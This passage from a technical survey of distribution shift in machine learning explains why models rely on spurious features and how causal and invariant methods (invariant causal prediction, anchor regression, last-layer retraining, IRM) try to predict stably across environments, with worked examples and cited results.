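The causal predictor is X₁, and its mean squared error is the variance of U, which is 1. ERM has a lower error in training. X₁ and X₂ each estimate Y with an error variance of 1, and their errors are independent, so the best predictor is their average, 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5.

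Suppose the deployment laboratory has a different k. ERM's prediction now misses Y by 0.5(1 − k)X₁ + (1 − 0.5k)U − 0.5N, so its mean squared error is

0.25(1 − k)² + (1 − 0.5k)² + 0.25

The table compares it with the causal predictor, with a compromise that puts less weight on X₂, and with the best predictor for someone who knows the new k.

| k at deployment | ERM | 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂ | causal predictor | best for that k |
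|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 3.50 | 1.88 | 1 | 0.50 |

ERM and the causal predictor perform equally well when k² − 3k + 1 = 0, which gives k ≈ 0.38 and k ≈ 2.62. Between these values ERM is better. Even if the coefficient linking the reading to the illness shrinks by 60%, a modeller who dropped the reading in advance would have predicted better by keeping it.

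Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error over all environments in which P(Y | direct causes) is the same as in training. In our example, X₂ is pure noise when k = 0, so no predictor can have an error below 1 there. Every predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least 1, and the causal predictor's error is exactly 1 for every k. ERM's worst-case error is unbounded, because its error grows like 0.5k² when k is large in either direction. The same argument applies in general, because for any environment we can imagine another in which the causes have the same distribution but the remaining features carry no further information about Y, so no predictor can beat the causal one.

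The theorem depends on including such an environment. If k can only vary between 0.5 and 1.5, ERM's worst error is 0.88, and it beats the causal predictor even on worst-case error. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue that a guarantee against arbitrarily large changes is usually too conservative, because real changes are seldom that large.

Many modellers also care more about average error than about the worst case. Suppose the training data come from many laboratories, and k varies among them with mean 1 and variance 1. ERM on the pooled data then gives the compromise in the table, 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂. If the deployment laboratories come from the same population, its average error is 0.75, and no other linear predictor does better. With only a few training laboratories, using the causes alone can be better. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that if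 k varies around zero, pooling does no better on average than using the causes alone, and usually does worse, because the few laboratories will show a link by chance that new ones do not share. If k varies around some other value, the causal predictor has the lower average error once the variation is large enough.

### Finding the causes by comparing environments

A modeller who doesn't know the causal graph may still have data from several environments. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, uses the differences between them to look for direct causes:

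1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether Y depends on those features in the same way in all environments. A fast version fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
3. Keep the subsets that pass, and return only the features that appear in all of them.

In the example, let the first environment be the training laboratory, with k = 1. With enough data, the method's result depends on how the second environment differs from the first.

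| subset | only k changes, to 0 | only the variance of X₁ changes, to 4 | both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | passes | fails | fails |
| X₁ | passes | passes | passes |
| X₂ | fails | fails | fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | fails | passes | fails |
| returned by the method | nothing | X₁ | X₁ |

With probability at least 1 − α, every returned feature is a direct cause of Y. The set of true causes is invariant, so a test at level α wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts that set, the intersection of all accepted sets can contain only true causes. The modeller doesn't need to know what changed between environments, but the guarantee assumes that none of those changes acted directly on Y and that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

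The method is not guaranteed to find all the causes, or any of them. If only k changes, the distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes and the method returns nothing. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment, or when two subsets with no feature in common both pass. In a linear model with normal noise, the method can identify every direct cause if each variable other than Y has been the target of its own intervention, but few data sets meet these conditions.

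Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They held back the deletions needed to check each prediction. The method predicted that one gene would affect the other in eight pairs, and six of these predictions were correct. Random guessing would be correct about 9% of the time, and each rival method got one or two of its top eight pairs right. When they relaxed the requirement that the model fit the data well, the method predicted effects in 21 pairs, but only nine were correct.

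The same caution makes it a poor tool for prediction. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, used it to predict hourly bicycle rentals from four weather measurements, treating each day as an environment. It returned the empty set in all five rounds of testing, so it predicted the average every time. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares.

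Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use the same kind of test for prediction. They choose the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out data, rather than intersecting all the subsets that pass. In the table, that means X₁ in the first and third cases, and X₁ and X₂ together in the second. If all the environments are identical, their method keeps every useful feature, while invariant causal prediction returns none. But a subset that was invariant across the training environments may not be invariant at deployment. In the second case, there is no sign in the two environments that k could change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that no test on training data can establish invariance at deployment and that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

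### Effects that stay stable

X₂ passed the test in the second case, although it is an effect of Y, because the process that produces it was the same in both environments. Suppose the patient also has a blood test, X₃ := Y + M, where M is another independent noise term with variance 1, and every laboratory runs it in the same way. The predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₃ then has an error of 0.5 whatever k is, half that of the causal predictor. Having X₃ also reduces the benefit of using X₂. ERM on all three features has an error of 0.33 in training, but its error exceeds that of the stable pair once k drops below 0.5.

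A graph shows which features qualify. We add a node E for the environment, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may change. A set of features is invariant if, once we know their values, E gives no further information about Y. Including X₂ breaks invariance because X₂ is a common effect of E and Y (E → X₂ ← Y), and so does including anything downstream of it. X₃ has no arrow from E and can stay. The stable blanket of Y is the smallest set of features that keeps all the information about Y that remains after we discard the disturbed effects and everything downstream of them. It contains Y's direct causes, its undisturbed direct effects and any other causes of those effects.

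Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a medical example. A model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms, and the deployment population has a different range of skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. The causes are safe to use. If the other group of symptoms appears as before, adding it is also safe and can make the model more accurate. The causal graph doesn't show whether that group's appearance has changed, so the modeller needs medical knowledge or data from the new population to find out.

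*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proves that there is a largest usable set of features if interventions affect only a known set of variables and some further conditions hold. Any feature set that would add information about the average of Y beyond this set then has a relation to Y that does not carry over to the new environment. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies predictors that also account for the disturbed features by treating their values as if someone had set them from outside. It gives a condition on the causal graph under which using all the stable features is best in the worst case, and shows that a smaller set may be better when the condition fails.

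These results belong to a wider theory of transportability, which describes when one can calculate a quantity at deployment from the training distribution. The theory uses selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes, much like E, that mark the mechanisms that may differ between two settings. In the simplest case, P(Y | features) is invariant and one can use it unchanged. The clinic's correction for a new base rate is less simple because it combined the old P(X | Y) with data from unlabelled patients.

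### Between ERM and the causal predictor

Anchor regression is for changes of limited size. It needs a variable A, the anchor, which no other variable in the model affects and which records a source of variation in the training data, such as the hospital or the year. A is needed only in training. The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the part that it can't, and minimises

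average of (part not predicted by A)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)²

If γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals or years.

To apply this to the example, keep k at 1 but let half the training laboratories read 1 unit too high and half 1 unit too low, so that X₂ := Y + A + N, with A equal to 1 or −1. The best predictors have the form (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂, and miss Y by (1 − b)U − bN − bA. The method therefore minimises

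(1 − b)² + b² + γb²

which gives b = 1/(2 + γ). As γ grows, b approaches 0 and the predictor approaches the causal one. If a new laboratory reads t units too high, the error is (1 − b)² + b² + t²b².

| t at deployment | γ = 1 (ERM), b = 1/3 | γ = 5, b = 1/7 | γ → ∞ (causal), b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.08 | 1 |

The loss that anchor regression minimises is the same expression with γ in place of t². It therefore equals the largest error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ, and minimising it gives the best worst-case error for shifts of up to √γ, or about 2.2 when γ = 5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for linear models in general. The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the variables in training, and only those up to √γ times as large. The modeller has to decide how large a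 shift to prepare for, and cross-validation on the training data may not help. In the bicycle study, Zuo and Wang used it to choose γ and got γ = 1 every time, which is least squares.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues recover causal coefficients in the limit γ → ∞ under the assumptions of instrumental variables, a standard method in economics. The main assumption is that the anchor affects Y only through the features. Without it, the coefficients in the limit may not be causal, but their theorem about prediction still holds, even if the anchor affects Y or a hidden cause directly.

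This generality is useful because the true causal coefficient can be a bad predictor when a hidden cause changes. In one of their examples, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, and the direct effect of X on Y is 1. When H shifts, ordinary least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 both beat the predictor with coefficient 1, however large the shift. X reflects H, so a larger coefficient on X captures some of H's effect on Y. The causal predictor's worst-case guarantee covers interventions on the features, not on hidden causes of Y.

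### Using an unstable feature differently

At k = −1, X₂ is as informative as it was in training, and only the sign of the relation has changed. Someone who knew this could predict with (X₁ − X₂)/2, which has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. In this example, unlabelled deployment data are enough to estimate k, because X₂ = kX₁ + kU + N and so the slope of a regression of X₂ on X₁ is k.

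Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, develop this idea for classification. Their illustration uses images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. The digit's colour is also associated with the label, but the association varies. Their method works as follows:

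1. Train a classifier on the stable feature, here the shape, and use its predictions as provisional labels for the deployment images.
2. Fit a second classifier that predicts these labels from the unstable feature alone.
3. Correct the second classifier for the known error rate of the provisional labels.
4. Combine the two classifiers.

The second step has to leave out the shape, because a model trained on both shape and colour would predict the provisional labels perfectly from the shape and would not learn to use colour.

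Suppose that at deployment red indicates the label 5–9 in a share c of images, and green indicates 0–4 equally often. Colour then agrees with the provisional label in a share

0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

If colour and the provisional labels agree in 30% of the images, then c = 0.1. Colour is wrong 90% of the time, so reversing its predictions gives 90% accuracy. The provisional labels were only 75% accurate, but their mistakes had nothing to do with colour, so they averaged out. Eastwood and colleagues prove that even a stable classifier barely better than chance is good enough, given sufficient unlabelled data.

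The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label within each environment. To see what can happen otherwise in the linear example, suppose k is still 1 at deployment, but exposure to the toxin also lowers the laboratory reading directly, so that X₂ := Y − 2X₁ + N. The slope of X₂ on X₁ is again −1. A modeller who concludes that k = −1 will use (X₁ − X₂)/2, and the error will be 2.5 instead of 0.5. The best predictor is now 1.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, which gives X₂ the opposite sign. More unlabelled data would not reveal the mistake, because X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution as they would if k were −1. The modeller has to justify the independence assumption using knowledge of how the features arise.

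### Deciding from the deployment inputs

Zuo and Wang propose a more limited adjustment, which leaves each predictor as it is and chooses between predictors. They have in mind problems where some direct causes of Y are missing from the data. A feature that doesn't cause Y can then be useful as a proxy for a missing cause, as long as the link between them holds. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, needs many training environments:

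1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations, and record each predictor's error there.
3. Train a selector that uses the summary to choose the predictor with the lowest error, or to average several.
4. At deployment, summarise a batch of unlabelled inputs and let the selector choose.

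In the X₁, Y, X₂ example, the slope of X₂ on X₁ would be a good summary. Suppose again that k varies among the training laboratories with mean 1 and variance 1, so that the pooled predictor is 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂. The pooled predictor beats the causal one when k is between about 0.21 and 4.79, so the selector could learn to keep X₂ when the slope is in that range and drop it otherwise. At k = −1, the selector would still do worse than a method that reversed the sign of the coefficient on X₂.

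Zuo and Wang's main example has a recorded cause C, a hidden cause H and a proxy W:

Y := H + C + noise, W := H − C + noise

All the variables on the right have variance 1. In the simulations, the environments differed in the mean of H or in extra noise in C or W. The method's mean squared error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using C and W and 3.38 for always using C alone.

They also compared the selector with a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary. The contextual predictor did better in the basic simulation, with an error of 1.81, but worse when they added five or more irrelevant features or made the training shifts much weaker than those at deployment. It also did better on the bicycle data, with an error of 30.4, compared with 33.8 for the selector and 35.1 for least squares. On census data, where the task was to predict income in states not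 used for training, both improved on least squares by less than 1%.

No summary of the inputs can distinguish between two shifts that change the inputs in the same way. Suppose the two predictors were fitted without any shift, so that one is C and the other is 1.5C + 0.5W. We then add noise of variance 6 to either the hidden cause or the proxy.

| | noise added to H | noise added to W |
|---|---|---|
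| variance of W | 9 | 9 |
| correlation of W with C | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| error using C alone | 8 | 2 |
| error using C and W | 3 | 3 |

In the first case, the extra variation in W comes from a cause of Y, so dropping W would be a serious mistake. In the second, the extra variation is unrelated to Y, so W should be dropped. C and W have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any rule based only on the inputs must make the same choice in both. Zuo and Wang simulated such a pair of shifts and found that their method's error fell between those of the two fixed predictors. The contextual predictor has the same limitation. For linear models in which environments differ only in means and added noise, they show that this ambiguity can arise only through a hidden cause. If coefficients can also change, it can arise without one, as happened when exposure began to lower the laboratory reading.

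A few labelled cases from the deployment environment can resolve the ambiguity. Kostin and colleagues show that, in linear regression with plentiful training data and inputs that have not changed too much, the number of labels needed to choose among several candidate predictors is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap in error between the best candidate and the next best. They also prove that no method can reliably manage with substantially fewer. At k = 0 in the first example, the gap between the causal predictor and ERM is 0.5. If it were 0.005, the modeller would need about 100 times as many labels, although choosing the wrong predictor would increase the error by only 0.005. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes in the mechanisms tend to produce large gaps. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, which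 is also when the modeller needs the fewest labels to use it.

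## Why does training pick the unreliable feature when a reliable one would do?

If the stable features are noisy, a spurious feature adds information about the label, and ERM uses it because it lowers the training error. The laboratory reading X₂ in the previous section was such a feature. But predictors also rely on spurious features when a stable feature gives the right label every time, as an animal's shape does in a clear photograph. A spurious feature can't improve on a perfect one, so this case needs a different explanation.

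### A noisy stable feature

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, illustrate the first case with two features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus normal noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in the stable feature and 4 in the spurious one. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by 1 divided by its variance, so it predicts the sign of

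stable + 0.25 × spurious

A predictor that uses both features is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the stable feature. If the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses at deployment, the accuracy of the predictor that uses both falls to 74.9%.

If the variance of the stable feature's noise falls to 0.01, the best weight on the spurious feature drops from a quarter of the stable feature's weight to a four-hundredth, and reversing the spurious correlation does almost no harm. Noise therefore can't explain failures on tasks where the stable feature is nearly perfect.

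### Cows, camels and easy tasks

Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, but at deployment every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. A classifier trained in the ordinary way becomes far less accurate, although the animals' shapes are as informative as before.

To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of easy tasks, using five constraints that each rule out a simpler reason for failure:

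- The stable features determine the label perfectly, which rules out the noisy case above.
- The stable features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise the deployment photographs might show half-hidden animals that are hard to recognise against any background.
- The stable and spurious features are independent given the label. Among camels, for example, the colour of the background is unrelated to the animal's exact shape.
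- The spurious feature has only two values in training, −B and +B. If there were many weak spurious features, a classifier could add them up and separate the training data perfectly.
- The input contains the stable and spurious features separately. To show what can happen otherwise, Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line through one colour channel of every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The line had nothing to do with the class. When they made it brighter at deployment, like a camera fault, a network's accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points.

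The simplest easy task has four kinds of example, since each animal is a cow or a camel and stands on grass or sand. The label and the shape are both +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background is +B for grass and −B for sand. A linear classifier computes the score a × shape + b × background and predicts "cow" if the score is positive. An example's margin is its label times its score, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The margin is a + Bb for an animal on its usual background and a − Bb for one on the unusual background.

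When a linear model can separate the classes, training it with cross-entropy leads in the long run to the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights, measured by √(a² + b²), that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here the conditions are

a + Bb ≥ 1 and a − Bb ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives a ≥ 1, and a = 1 with b = 0 satisfies both, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. It does so even if 99% of cows stand on grass, because one exception imposes the same second condition as a thousand. The four points therefore reproduce the correlation between animal and background, but they don't reproduce the failure.

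### Geometric skew

Real animals differ in how easy they are to recognise. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the stable features of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the weights had to grow as they added examples. They suspect that larger samples contain harder cases, but don't prove it. The examples that break the spurious correlation are few, so separating them by class takes smaller weights than separating the whole data set. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

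Suppose B = 1, and shape values now vary in size, with those near zero the hardest to recognise. The hardest animals on the usual background have a shape value of ±0.25. The few animals on the unusual background include no such hard cases, and their smallest value is ±1. The conditions become

0.25a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1

A classifier that uses only shape needs a = 4. But a = 1.6 and b = 0.6 also satisfy both conditions, with weights of size only 1.7. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background for the hard cases, while shape outweighs the background in the exceptions. At deployment, a hard animal on the unusual background has a margin of 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong.

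Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general result. Let r be the size of the weights that separate the exceptions using stable features alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. When B = 1, and leaving out some small terms, the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 1/4 and the limits on b are 0 and 3, which don't narrow it down much. If r is 0.01, b is at least 0.8, so reversing the background reduces the margin by at least 1.6, when it may have been only 1 to begin with. If r is 1, there is no skew, and b can't be above 0.

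They tested this on several data sets. On MNIST, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added feature that disagreed with the label at deployment. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as they raised the feature's correlation with the label in training from none to complete. On CIFAR-10, they added lines whose colours matched the class in half of the training images. A network lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the colours stopped indicating the class.

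The effect also appeared in a dataset of people's habits and measurements, where the task was to distinguish higher from lower levels of obesity. Nagarajan and colleagues chose a training sample in which using public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A linear classifier trained on this sample was right for 99.5% of test cases where the two agreed and 57.2% where they disagreed. The same kind of classifier made no mistakes when trained on the original data.

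A geometric skew can arise even if the changed feature is unrelated to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, with only about 20 green images among 18,000, and trained a network on them. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 points when tested on green images alone. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a copy of the picture in the blue images, but a negative, with light and dark reversed, in the green ones. A pattern in this difference that indicates a dog in nearly all the training images therefore indicates a cat in the green ones.

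### Statistical skew

Training also stops after a finite time, so it may not reach the max-margin classifier. In the four-point example with B = 1, a share p of the animals appear on their usual background. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. At first every example has the same loss, so the first step changes b by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times as much as a. If p is 0.9, b initially grows 0.8 times as fast as a.

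Nagarajan and colleagues solved the rest of the process exactly for the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy. After training time t,

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The spurious weight b levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 for p = 0.9. The stable weight a keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of t. The table gives the ratio b/a.

| training time | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
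|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and prove that the same slow decay occurs in every easy task without a geometric skew.

The classifier in the table still labels all four points correctly, because a is larger than b. The leftover weight on the spurious feature can cause errors when that feature becomes stronger or the shape becomes harder to see. At t = 100, for example, a misleading background four times as strong as in training would outweigh the shape.

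To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of 30,000 MNIST images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't affect the max-margin classifier, because they add no new conditions. But the network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable than one trained without duplicates when the spurious feature changed in strength or reversed. A test with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave the same result, although even the network trained without either skew was not completely robust. The two skews account for every failure of linear classifiers on easy tasks, but networks evidently also fail for other reasons.

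The two skews also need different remedies. Repeating the exceptions until the groups are equally large removes the statistical skew. It leaves the geometric skew unchanged, for the same reason that importance weights lose their effect in networks trained for a long time.

### Memorising the exceptions

A model can also fit the exceptions by memorising them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that enlarging a network well beyond the size at which it fits every training example lowers its average test error but can raise its error on small groups. One of the paper's data sets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds from other pictures.

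| training images | land background | water background |
|---|---|---|
| landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The proposed explanation is that training favours models that have to memorise fewer examples. A network that classifies by the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, which may be fewer than the birds it would fail to recognise if it classified by the bird itself. Giving the exceptions extra weight makes a small network use the bird, because it can't memorise them, but a large network can memorise them whatever their weight. Discarding examples from the large groups works better, because the background then no longer predicts the bird.

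Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that this analysis assumes a noisy stable feature. They show that the failure can occur even when the stable feature has no noise and the model is small. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features. One feature always equaled the label. The spurious feature was 10 or −10 and had the same sign as the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 features were random noise. A linear model learned to classify every training example correctly. On test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model was right less than 40% of the time, and it still did worse than guessing after 50,000 passes through the training data.

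A simplified version with a single exception shows why. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1. A weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature instead gives every ordinary example a margin of 2 and the exception a margin of −2. The exception then needs another 3 to reach a margin of 1, and the model can get this from the noise because no other example shares the exception's pattern of 298 noise values. The pattern has a length of about √298, or 17, so noise weights with a total size of 3/17, or about 0.17, are enough. The total size of all the weights is then √(0.2² + 0.17²), or about 0.26, roughly a quarter of what the stable feature needs. But a new exception has different noise, so its margin is about −2 and the model gets it wrong.

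Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the stable one when there are few exceptions, many noise features and a large enough spurious feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples, so overparameterisation can't be the whole explanation. They also criticise Nagarajan and colleagues for treating any positive weight on the spurious feature as a failure, and give an example in which a classifier with such a weight is still 100% accurate. But the two accounts are compatible, because noise features make the exceptions easy to separate with small weights, which is a geometric skew of the kind Nagarajan and colleagues describe. The four-point data set had no noise features, so the classifier couldn't memorise an exception.

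If large margins are the problem, a different loss should help. In the simplified example, the margins are unequal, at about 2 for the ordinary examples and 1 for the exception. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, a linear model with the same margin on every example uses only the stable feature, as long as it has fewer features than examples. They therefore tried four losses that penalise overly large margins, one of which adds a multiple of the squared score to cross-entropy. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the spurious feature. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of particular social groups are spurious.

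| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| the four new losses | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| cross-entropy, no group labels for tuning | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| the four new losses, no group labels for tuning | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The new losses did better on all three data sets, with or without group labels, though these results are averages of only two runs. Choosing a better learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also improved ordinary training by more than 20 points on CelebA. Puli and colleagues think large values of both keep the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also finds that a large learning rate makes models more robust in tasks where the stable feature is perfect.

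More data may not solve the problem. Models that do better on the training distribution usually do better on other distributions too, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that this relation can reverse when the training data are noisy and have many irrelevant features. Larger data sets did not prevent the reversal and sometimes made it worse.

### Simple features first

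Neural networks may also favour a feature because it is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

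In their best-known experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Randomly swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the networks' predictions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% when trained on those alone.

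Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks ignored the complex features and reached about 95% accuracy, even after an extensive search over training settings. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

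Shah and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with an account based on margins, because a classifier that used all the features would have had a much larger margin, and the networks didn't find it. Puli and colleagues reply that simplicity bias describes the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later, or why it prefers one linear feature over another, as in their own task. Both accounts may be right about different models, because the max-margin results concern linear models trained for a very long time, while Shah and colleagues trained nonlinear networks for a limited time.

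Recent theory supports the claim about early training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a network, that the spurious feature is learned faster at first if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and stable features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. The factor 2α − 1 is the same one that set the first step in the four-point example. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the stable one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose true label depends on whether two inputs agree, so that neither input is informative alone. The network learns a simple linear shortcut before it learns this rule.

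### Learned but underused

A network that ignores a stable feature in its predictions may still have learned it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

| agreement between bird and background in training | worst group, normal backgrounds | worst group, grey background |
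|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem was mainly in the last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. They therefore kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small data set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This amounts to logistic regression on the learned features. The table gives accuracy before and after this retraining.

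| | worst group | average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The results were about as good as those of Group DRO, a method that uses group labels throughout training. The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where relying on the correlation usually gives the right answer. The gain on CelebA is partly due to a weak baseline, since Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with ordinary training when they used group labels to tune it.

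Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited the stacked images. When the digit always agreed with the label, their network had 0% accuracy in the worst group, much as Shah and colleagues would predict. But when the lower half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still recover that feature with high accuracy. For cars and trucks, it could do so reliably only if the digit disagreed with the label in at least a few training images. Simplicity bias can keep a network from learning a feature well, but only in the more extreme cases.

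The Waterbirds networks may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on Waterbirds, because they were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining isn't always necessary, since the stacked-image networks learned the reliable feature without it, but it isn't always enough either. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a network trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

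Later work has found other limits. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traced shortcuts through vision models and found that no single layer was responsible. Earlier layers mostly picked up the spurious feature, and later ones lost information about the stable feature. Retraining the last layer can't recover information lost before it. The amount lost varied with the data and the type of network, so a modeller has to test whether the stable feature is still there, for example by fitting a new last layer to a small balanced sample.

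## Can a stable predictor be learned by comparing environments?

A modeller who doesn't know which associations are unstable may be able to find out by comparing training data from several environments. If an association is stronger in one environment than in another, that is a reason to distrust it. Suppose 90% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, compared with 80% in another's, while the animals look the same in both. The modeller can see this difference only by keeping the two collections apart, because pooling them leaves a single strong association between cows and grass, with no sign that it is unreliable.

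Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method, which they named IRM after the paper's title, *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which discards information about what varies between them. Invariant causal prediction also compares environments, but it searches for a stable set among the recorded variables. In a photograph those variables are pixels, and a cow can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed set of pixels will reliably identify it. IRM instead learns its own features from the pixels.

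### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write R_e for the risk in training environment e. The aim is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

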